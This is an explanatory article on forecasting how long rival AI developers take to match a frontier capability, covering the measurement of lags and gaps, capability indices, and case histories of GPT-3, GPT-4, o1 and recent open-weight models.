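# Time-to-parity forecasts: how long other developers take to match a frontier AI capability

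## What a time-to-parity forecast says and who makes one

In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, said three to five years was a realistic time for China to catch up with the United States in artificial intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. His statement is a time-to-parity forecast, an estimate of how long after one developer shows a capability another developer will match it. Governments, companies and security teams use such estimates to plan for when a capability that one company controls will be available to several companies, or to anyone.

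A time-to-parity forecast has five parts: a leader, a capability, a rival, a threshold that counts as a match, and a date. Yao left most of them open. His leader and rival are both countries with several competing laboratories, and "catch up" could mean an equal score on one test or equal usefulness across all kinds of work. Only his date is fairly firm, between early 2029 and early 2031. Logan Graham, who heads the team at the US company Anthropic that looks for dangers in its own models, was more specific. He estimated that other developers would take 6 to 18 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Lin and Yao could both be right, because surpassing is harder than matching.

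With all five parts and a probability, a forecast might read: "There is a 60 per cent chance that by 31 December 2027 a company other than Anthropic will have released a model that scores at least 75 on test T, as run by organisation O." Unlike "China will catch up", this is specific enough for anyone to check.

A time-to-parity forecast can depend heavily on which capability it covers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of today's AI systems as "jagged" because the best ones can answer expert science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A rival can therefore match the leader in one field and stay well behind in another. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found the Chinese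 model DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the top US models in mathematics but closer to GPT-5, an older US model, in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service.

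A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on the same work. The frontier is the best performance that any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Outsiders can observe only the public frontier, which covers the models they can test or use. The difference matters for Mythos because, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, Anthropic withheld it from the public and opened it to roughly 50 partner organisations. It also matters for rivals, because outsiders can't count a company as having reached parity if it has trained an equal model in secret.

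### Lag and gap

A lag is a difference in time, as in "four months behind". A gap is a difference in score on the same date, as in "eight points behind". Suppose that a leader and a rival have the following best scores on some benchmark, and that the leader first reached 60 on 1 January:

| Date | Leader's best score | Rival's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 60 | 45 |
| 1 May | 70 | 45 |
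| 1 July | 75 | 60 |
| 1 September | 75 | 60 |

On 1 July the rival releases a model that scores 60, and the gap that day is 15 points. The release lag, the time from the leader first reaching a level to the rival releasing a model at that level, is six months. By 1 September neither company has released anything new, so the gap and that model's release lag are unchanged. But the standing lag, the time since the leader first reached the rival's current best level, has grown to eight months. The score of 70 is an unmatched level because the leader reached it on 1 May and the rival still has not, so in September its lag is known only to exceed four months.

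If the leader had released nothing after January, the rival's July model would have closed the gap, but the release lag would still have been six months. A lag and a gap can therefore give different impressions of the same race, and news reports use both. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and US models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the leading US model 65 points on a well-known index and the leading Chinese model 47, and suggested that the lag might reach nine months. To convert either gap into months, the reader also needs to know when the US leader passed the Chinese score.

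Measuring a gap in benchmark points has another weakness. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. Months are equal units, but a lag measured in months is still partly affected by this problem, because forecasters have to use the same imperfect scale to judge when two models are level.

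### Three common measures

Most of the published lags and gaps rest on one of three measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates it from results on many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview of June 2026. The models need not all have taken the same tests, because Epoch AI estimates the capability of each model (C), the difficulty of each benchmark (D) and the steepness of each benchmark (a) together, with a method that comes from educational testing:

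expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no meaning outside the scale. When a model moves from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, where scores increase more gradually with capability. Anthropic calculates its own version of the scale, which includes unpublished benchmarks, so its numbers differ from those based on public data, as thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3*.

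The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are and does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. The estimates are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites one of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. In November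 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of evaluation scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version with nine evaluations, mainly in text and in English, that gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company changes the tests and weights between versions, which changes the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its maximum setting, had 52 points in August 2026, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. In September, Artificial Analysis gave the same model at the same setting 38 points on version 4.3. Scores from different months are comparable only if they come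 from the same version.

### Four different rivals

The question of how long others will take to match a frontier AI capability has at least four answers, because "others" can mean another leading closed laboratory, the best Chinese developer, the best open-weight model, or a model that runs on one ordinary computer.

The first developer to match a frontier capability is usually a competing closed laboratory. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model and would also release it only to a small set of companies. This kind of parity gives a second company the capability without opening it to the public, and both companies can still refuse users and watch for abuse.

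The leading Chinese developer can change. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading US companies with a changing group of dozens in China. During 2026, reporters treated models from DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Moonshot AI as the Chinese challenger. A forecast about "China" is therefore about whichever Chinese company does best, and it can come true even if the most closely watched company falls behind.

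Open-weight models raise a separate problem of control, since a developer cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, so public debate tends to treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as one category. Tom's Hardware, for instance, draws a conclusion about Chinese models from Mozilla's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. This overlap could change at any time if a Chinese laboratory kept its best weights private or a US one published its own.

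An open-weight model may be far too large for a private owner to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters, which take up about 850 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the same compression and fit on a good graphics card. Willison found it only one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. A model of this size can run without a data centre or cloud provider, so nobody else is in a position to notice what its owner does with it.

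Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate lags for open-weight models in general (four months), their cyber capabilities (six to seven months) and models that fit on consumer hardware (up to a year). Tom's Hardware reports what seems to be the cyber figure as a difference in "intelligence". Someone who repeats that description unknowingly substitutes one capability for another, and a forecast built on it will be about the wrong capability.

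### Who makes the estimates

Nearly everyone who knows enough to estimate a lag has some stake in the answer. Knowing what that stake is helps a reader decide which assumptions to check first, though having one is not evidence of bad faith.

A leading laboratory can benefit from a forecast that rivals will catch up soon or from one that they will take a long time. A short forecast strengthens the case for urgent defensive work, export controls on chips, and measures against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A long one gives customers and investors reason to expect the lead to last. After the Mythos announcement, Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of signalling "most powerful". Laboratories that trail also have mixed interests. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be growing,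 just after Zhipu and another start-up, MiniMax, had together raised over a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock market. His warning carries some weight because new shareholders would have preferred to hear the opposite, but it also supports any request for more computing power.

Government institutes have access and technical staff, and they answer to governments with policies to defend. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier and judged that the gap was widening, while DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer US systems. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also writes the chip export rules, and a growing lag would suggest that those rules work. However, CAISI and Artificial Analysis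 used different tests, and CAISI reported the gap in months while the index uses points, so their results could differ without either being biased. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a shrinking lag for open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. UK AISI's job is to study AI risks, and a short lag makes that work look more urgent.

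Independent researchers such as Epoch AI and METR have a good incentive to be accurate because they depend on their reputation for it, but they also have ties to the companies they measure. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and members of its safety team helped write it, though Epoch holds full rights over the index. METR needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

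Officials more often describe the current lag than forecast future ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the United States had only a six- to nine-month lead on China. His estimate is a forecast only if one assumes that the lag will be the same for the next capability. After a strong Chinese release in July 2026, Sacks also argued that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. A short lead supports that argument, while a long one helps those who want room to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can slow their AI work only by as much as their lead allows. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer.

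For investors, the estimate bears directly on share prices. Gul writes that DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs that leaderboard, said investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses came to prefer free Chinese models to expensive closed ones. A fund with money in OpenAI or Anthropic would want a long lag and a Zhipu shareholder a short one, and either can profit from a persuasive estimate well before the forecast date.

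## Defining parity: what the histories of GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 show

Two careful people can measure how far the same model trails its rivals and arrive at 16 months and 71 days. Both figures exist for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and neither is a mistake. They differ because the people who calculated them made different decisions about what counts as parity. Before estimating anything, a forecaster has to decide:

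- which capability counts, and what result on it is a match;
- which developers count as rivals, and whether their models must be open to everyone;
- which events start and stop the clock, since a developer may finish training a model, announce it, let customers use it and publish its weights on four different dates;
- whose test results settle the matter;
- whether the rival must match the leader's costs as well as its performance.

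The histories of three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, show how much each decision can change the answer.

### GPT-3: seven months, or more than 29

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Two years later, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traced how similar models had spread to other developers. The study took about 500 hours and drew on interviews and emails with some 30 experts. It supports several answers to how long GPT-3 went unmatched.

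| What counts as a match | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind has a better model, Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 19 |
| Meta offers OPT-175B, about as good as GPT-3, to approved researchers | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can download a model that is clearly better | not by 15 November 2022 | more than 29 |

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had Gopher for a year before outsiders learned of it. Suppose someone had predicted in May 2020 that another developer would have a better model within a year. Someone judging by the public evidence would have called the prediction wrong in May 2021 but right in December 2021. The starting date is uncertain too. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind held its Gopher paper back for nine months. If we count from when each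 paper could have been ready, the gap between them shrinks from 19 months to about 14.

The right start date also depends on what the rival already knows. Cottier argues that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful it would be, which OpenAI's publication gave them. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. The announcement is therefore the natural start date for a rival that needs proof that an idea works, but the date when the leader finished training may be more informative for one already working on the same idea.

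Meta's OPT-175B shows how much can depend on the threshold. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3, and its model did about 2 per cent worse on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same design, was trained from scratch and performed within 2 per cent of the original, so OPT-175B only just qualified. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would have failed, and GPT-3 would have gone more than two years without a replication. Cottier calls the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and says he chose it partly because Meta's paper described the two models as comparable. Setting a threshold with the result already known is reasonable in a history, but a forecaster who did so could count a wrong forecast as correct.

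A forecaster could also define parity by what goes into a model. In Cottier's database, a "GPT-3-like" model is of the same general type as GPT-3 and took a comparable amount of computation to train. His study sets the minimum at 10^23 arithmetic operations. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, met this definition and was free for anyone to download by July 2022, at most 26 months after GPT-3. Yet that November, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that nobody had made a model indisputably better than GPT-3 freely available. A definition by inputs is easy to check when developers disclose how much computation they used, but it becomes outdated as training methods improve. Cottier estimates that the training recipe of DeepMind's later Chinchilla model cut the computation needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third. A developer who used that recipe could match GPT-3's performance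 and still miss a threshold set at GPT-3's level of computation.

The choice of rivals matters just as much. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but fell short with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by two months, compared with two weeks for the better-resourced Meta, and that the lack of ready-made training data delayed it by another four weeks. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and a focus on machine learning, sometimes working with a university or a state body. So if a forecast had covered only universities or small independent groups acting alone, none of them would have matched GPT-3 in that time.

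Money and experience explain most of this difference:

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures are Cottier's estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. He also estimates that in 2022 a developer with a total computing budget of $2 million would have needed skills and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million it could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years' experience of training large models would have been enough.

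Whether cost belongs in the definition depends on the purpose of the forecast. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words would cost $240 in computing with a privately run copy of BLOOM, compared with $4,000 with GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. For someone planning to produce propaganda in bulk, BLOOM could be more useful than GPT-3 even if it wrote slightly worse. But the $240 excludes setting up the model, which Cottier thought would take a very good computer-science graduate about three months.

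### GPT-4: one model, several lags

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It topped the ECI for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That Claude version's name is dated 29 February, which makes the lag 352 days. Epoch AI dates the release to 4 March in a table of test scores, which makes the lag 356 days. The four-day difference would change the outcome of a forecast with a deadline at the end of February, though it seldom matters otherwise.

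Those 352 days are the time it took to overtake GPT-4, and a model that only equalled it could have come sooner. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, did about as well on one test. Epoch AI's table gives Claude 2 a score of 35 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. This is weak evidence of parity, however. Each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, and guessing every answer would score about 25 per cent, so the test could barely distinguish the models of 2023. The name "GPT-4" also covers more than one model. The version that scored 33 per cent dates from June 2023, and the GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released that November scored 43 per cent.

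Two sources give different lags for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published on 23 July 2024. TIME, reporting on a 2024 Epoch AI study led by Cottier, wrote that Llama took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4 on technical benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 71 days behind.

The 16-month figure counts forward from the release of the original GPT-4 to the release of an open model that matched it. Raschka instead counted back from Llama's release to that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. His article gives only the number of days, but 71 days before Llama's release is 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a considerably stronger successor to GPT-4. The two figures are thus release lags for different capability levels, both of which Llama reached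 on the same day. The forward count is the relevant one for estimating how long open models will lack a capability that exists today, while the backward count measures how dated an open model is when it is released.

Even the backward count shows only that no closed model in the comparison before GPT-4o had reached Llama's score, not that Llama equalled GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Llama scored 51 per cent, GPT-4o 49, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days before Llama, 56. Raschka's rule would skip GPT-4o and measure the lag from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving 33 days, although Claude scored five points higher than Llama and GPT-4o's two-point shortfall is within the margin of error. Raschka's chart also begins in May 2024, so it might omit an older closed model that had already reached Llama's score, in which case the true lag would be longer than 71 days.

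The measured lag also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains that the Progress Index combines all of the company's evaluations into a single estimate of general capability, using the same kind of statistical model as the ECI. Other tests support the longer lag. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. *Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is less favourable still to open models. It averages four benchmarks from the period and sets the best result at 100. By this measure Llama scored 86, which only closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. No open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out, and even that match was approximate,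 at 94.1 to 95.5.

Tests from a different year can change the order again. Using a 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, level with Claude 3 Opus. That version's tests are hard enough for 2026 models, so 2023 models all score near the bottom, and yaroslavvb warns that their order there is unreliable. Tests from the time of a release better separate the models of that time. A forecaster can't know which tests will be in use in two years, so they need to choose one in advance and make sure that somebody will still be running it.

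Whether a forecast about "open" models came true can also depend on how "open" is defined. Meta called Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for the term, published a definition in 2024 that also requires developers to release the training data and code. Meta releases neither, and its licence forbids military and certain other uses, as TIME reported. By that definition, Llama did not fulfil a forecast that an "open-source model" would match GPT-4, even though thousands of people could run it on their own machines.

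### o1: matching a method and matching its results

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The full o1 followed in December. Epoch AI found that o1 beat the best downloadable model then available, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

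The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days behind, which is equal to the time since o1-preview's release. By his rule, R1 had surpassed the closed models released before o1-preview but had not necessarily matched o1-preview.

R1 did not overtake the full o1 either. Epoch AI reports that o1 held first place on the ECI for a little over three months, and R1 came out during that time, so R1 can at best have tied with it. R1 did worse on WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not catch up with the closed ones. The time to parity can therefore be defended as 130 days if parity means building and publishing the same kind of model, as DeepSeek did, or as "not yet" if it means matching the best closed reasoning models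 on WeirdML.

Reasoning models also make it harder to define parity without considering cost. Users can often choose how much computation such a model uses on a question, and more computation tends to produce better answers. Artificial Analysis shows each model on the Progress Index at its highest-scoring setting. A rival can therefore match the leader on the index by using far more computation per question, even if that makes it too expensive for most uses.

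### A model resolution statement

All three histories ended by early 2025, so their lags do not describe the present. Epoch AI also measures current lags differently. Its four-month figure for open-weight models is an average since January 2026, not the time between two well-known releases. Measuring a lag still requires the same decisions, and a forecaster can make them in advance by writing resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether the forecast was right.

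Take the ability to turn security fixes into attacks. When the makers of a web browser repair a flaw, the code of the repair can become public before users receive the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the repair then has time to write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break into a computer. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had done this for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. A question about a stronger closed model, with invented names and numbers, could read as follows:

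> *When will an open-weight model match Model L, version 1.0, at writing exploits from browser security fixes?* Organisation O has a private set of 200 fixes, and Model L wrote working exploits for 120 of them. A model matches L if it averages at least 120 working exploits on the same 200 fixes over three runs by O, with the same tools and time limit as L and at most $1,000 of computing per fix. A developer other than L's must have trained it. Training on L's outputs is allowed, but a copy of L's weights does not count. Anyone must be able to download the weights without approval, whatever the licence permits. The time to parity runs from 1 March 2027, when L's developer opened version 1.0 to paying customers, to the day the first matching model's weights become available, even if O publishes its results later. If no model released by 31 December 2028 passes, the answer is "not matched by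 that date". If O has stopped testing, Organisation P will run the same set. If neither has tested the leading open-weight models by 30 June 2029, the question is void.

The fixed score of 120 avoids arguments over whether a result 2 per cent short is close enough, which OPT-175B would have caused. O averages three runs because a model can gain or lose a few exploits by luck. The version number makes clear which model the rival has to match, which could be disputed with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo or o1-preview and o1. Because the fixes stay the same, nobody can switch to a newer benchmark that ranks the models differently, and because they are private, developers cannot train on them.

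The rule on dates deals with any delay between a model's release and its test, and excludes models like Gopher that exist only inside a company. Researchers who had to ask Meta for OPT-175B would not count as "anyone", but Llama's restrictive licence would not matter, since criminals ignore licences. The sentence on training prevents a forecaster who bet on a long lag from objecting that a rival only imitated L. Whether it did makes no difference to someone with an unpatched browser, though it may matter to L's developer.

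The last paragraph of the question covers the case where nobody runs the test. A missing result could then be mistaken for a failed one, and forecasters who expected a long lag would be scored as correct without evidence. There were also disputes over how to resolve the Mythos forecasts of 2026.

A test this precise excludes models that are almost as dangerous, such as one that wrote 115 exploits, or 120 at $1,300 each. A security team could ask the same question with several thresholds, say 60, 90 and 120 exploits, to learn when the danger begins to grow as well as when it reaches L's level.

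## Measuring the lag on public benchmarks

Once a forecaster has decided which models and which test count, calculating a lag takes only release dates and scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every model, old and new, on the same scale.
2. For the leaders and the rivals separately, draw a line showing the highest score that any model in the group had reached by each date. This running best rises in steps and never falls.
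3. Read off the rivals' best score on the day in question.
4. Find the day on which the leaders first reached that score, and count the time since then.

Let R(t) be the rivals' best score on day t, and let T(x) be the first day on which a leading model scored x or more. Then:

standing lag on day t = t − T(R(t))

For a single rival model that came out on day D with score S:

release lag = D − T(S)

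On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

yaroslavvb applies the release-lag formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but only for open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model. Just 23 of the 324 in the June 2026 snapshot did. Without this filter, every mediocre new model would add a long lag and make the best open developers look slower than they are.

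Comparing models on a single scale also requires using the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the two best open-weight models 54 points in April. The best open-weight model in yaroslavvb's June snapshot, the newer GLM-5.2, had only 51 because the snapshot used a different version.

### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October 2026 and, as Willison reported, promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Raschka's tracker includes the model and scores all models on the first version of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, so later changes to the tests can't distort his comparisons. A Japanese summary of his results, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives K3.1 Pro 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the weights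 came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 64 days before 4 November.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot opens K3.1 Pro to paying customers | 23 October | 52 |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | 4 November | 64 |
| Date of Raschka's scores | 3 December | 93 |

The 52-day and 64-day figures are release lags, the first for a rival model that people can pay to use and the second for one they can download. The 93-day figure is a standing lag, which had grown since the weights came out because no open-weight model had improved on K3.1 Pro. By 3 December Anthropic also had a better model, Claude Fable 5.2, whose score of 368 points made the gap 31 points.

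Because the lag grows between releases, the average release lag is shorter than the average standing lag over every day of the same period. Mozilla's September 2026 report on open models has a chart captioned "the gap resets every release cycle", as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* notes.

Using a different index shortens K3.1 Pro's lag by three weeks. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, which makes the lag to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights 43 days instead of 64.

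People who judge a model by more than its benchmark scores can estimate a much longer lag. Raschka's tracker puts the previous version, Kimi K3, 95 days behind. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* puts it at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, partly because Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. All of Kimi K3's benchmark results also came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used far more text per task than the leading closed models did on similar tests.

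### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI's equation, which relates a model's expected score to its capability (C) and to the benchmark's difficulty (D) and steepness (a), comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The only data are the scores. Fitting the equation means searching for the set of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together come closest to reproducing every score, for example by making this sum as small as possible:

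Σ (observed score − expected score)²

Suppose model A was run on tests 1 and 2, and model B on tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger and by how much. We can then work out how hard test 3 is compared with test 1, even though no model was run on both. With hundreds of models and dozens of tests, such overlaps connect all the models and tests.

To see what the terms do, we can recover them from the expected scores given earlier for models at 140 and 150 on the ECI: 25 and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, and 39 and 59 per cent on WeirdML. If p is the expected score as a fraction, the equation rearranges to:

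ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

For ARC-AGI, the left side is −1.10 at a capability of 140 and 0.94 at 150. It rises by 2.04 over ten points, so the steepness is 0.204, and it reaches zero at a difficulty of 145.4. The same calculation for WeirdML gives a steepness of 0.081 and a difficulty of 145.5. The two benchmarks are almost equally difficult, but ARC-AGI is two and a half times as steep. Two models, one four ECI points below that difficulty and the other four points above it, would score about 31 and 69 per cent on ARC-AGI but 42 and 58 per cent on WeirdML, so the reported gap between them could be 38 percentage points or 16, depending on the benchmark.

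Benchmark scores alone don't determine the capability scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every steepness. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the capability scores of two models in advance.

A benchmark is also a poor measure of models that are much too strong or too weak for it. The expected score changes by a × p × (1 − p) for each additional point of capability. This change is largest when the expected score is 50 per cent. At 98 per cent it is about a thirteenth as large, so even a big difference in capability barely changes the score. For the same reason, yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini, a small early model that ranked above clearly stronger open models of its time in the 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index.

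New scores can change the estimates for old models too. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.2 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147.3 in its May 2026 table. GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between the two models roughly halved although neither model had changed. Such revisions affect a measured lag only if they change which models count as level, but they make it unsafe to compare a gap in points from one edition of the table with a gap from another.

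### Why eight points and four months do not match

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, with an average gap of eight points. These two averages are inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has recently risen about 15 points a year, since at that rate eight points take 6.4 months.

Most of the difference probably comes from how Epoch AI allows for uncertainty. It uses a method called the bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the full set of benchmark scores and fitting the ECI to each one. Each sample is the same size as the full set, but some scores appear more than once and others not at all, so the index varies slightly from sample to sample. If an open model beats an earlier leading model in at least 5 per cent of these versions of the index, Epoch AI counts it as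 having caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model, found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The four-month figure is the average of those daily lags.

When Epoch AI instead required the open model's ECI score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the 6.4 months that the gap implies. The gap includes no 5 per cent allowance because it is the difference between the two best scores. At 15 points a year, four months of progress is five points, so the 5 per cent rule in effect gives open models a head start of about three points.

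A difference of a few ECI points can change the measured lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. On 28 May the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4, nearly eight points more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's level by 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so the standing lag on 28 May was at least 191 days, or 6.3 months. If the 5 per cent rule counted K2.6 as level with every leading model up to GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, the lag would be measured only from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models. That allowance of 2.6 points would cut the lag by more than two months, to 112 days, or 3.7 months.

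The rule suits someone who wants to know whether a rival might already have caught up, but it biases a best estimate towards short lags, because a model that loses in 95 per cent of the samples still counts as a match. It can also favour models with few test results, because their scores vary more from sample to sample and they win by chance more often. For a forecast, six months is a better starting point than four, which is closer to a lower limit.

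The uncertainty ranges of most recent models in Epoch AI's table, including K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5), extend much further up than down. This suggests that a change in the sample tends to move these models' scores up or down together. Epoch AI therefore compares two models within the same sample instead of checking whether their ranges overlap. The top of K2.6's range almost reaches GPT-5.5 Pro's score, but this doesn't by itself show that the two could be level.

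Converting points into months at a constant rate is also rough, because the frontier rises unevenly. Epoch AI described the eight-point gap of May 2026 as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It had described the seven-point gap of October 2025 as similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. *On Kimi K3* says that the lag has shrunk in months, but that "the months are denser now". If progress speeds up, a rival can get closer in time while falling further behind in capability.

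### Levels that nobody has matched yet

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate has a different weakness. It averages the horizontal distance between the two lines from January 2023 to October 2025, but only across levels that both had reached. The best open model with a score, DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025, was at 139.6 while the closed frontier was at 150, so most of the levels in between had no effect on the average.

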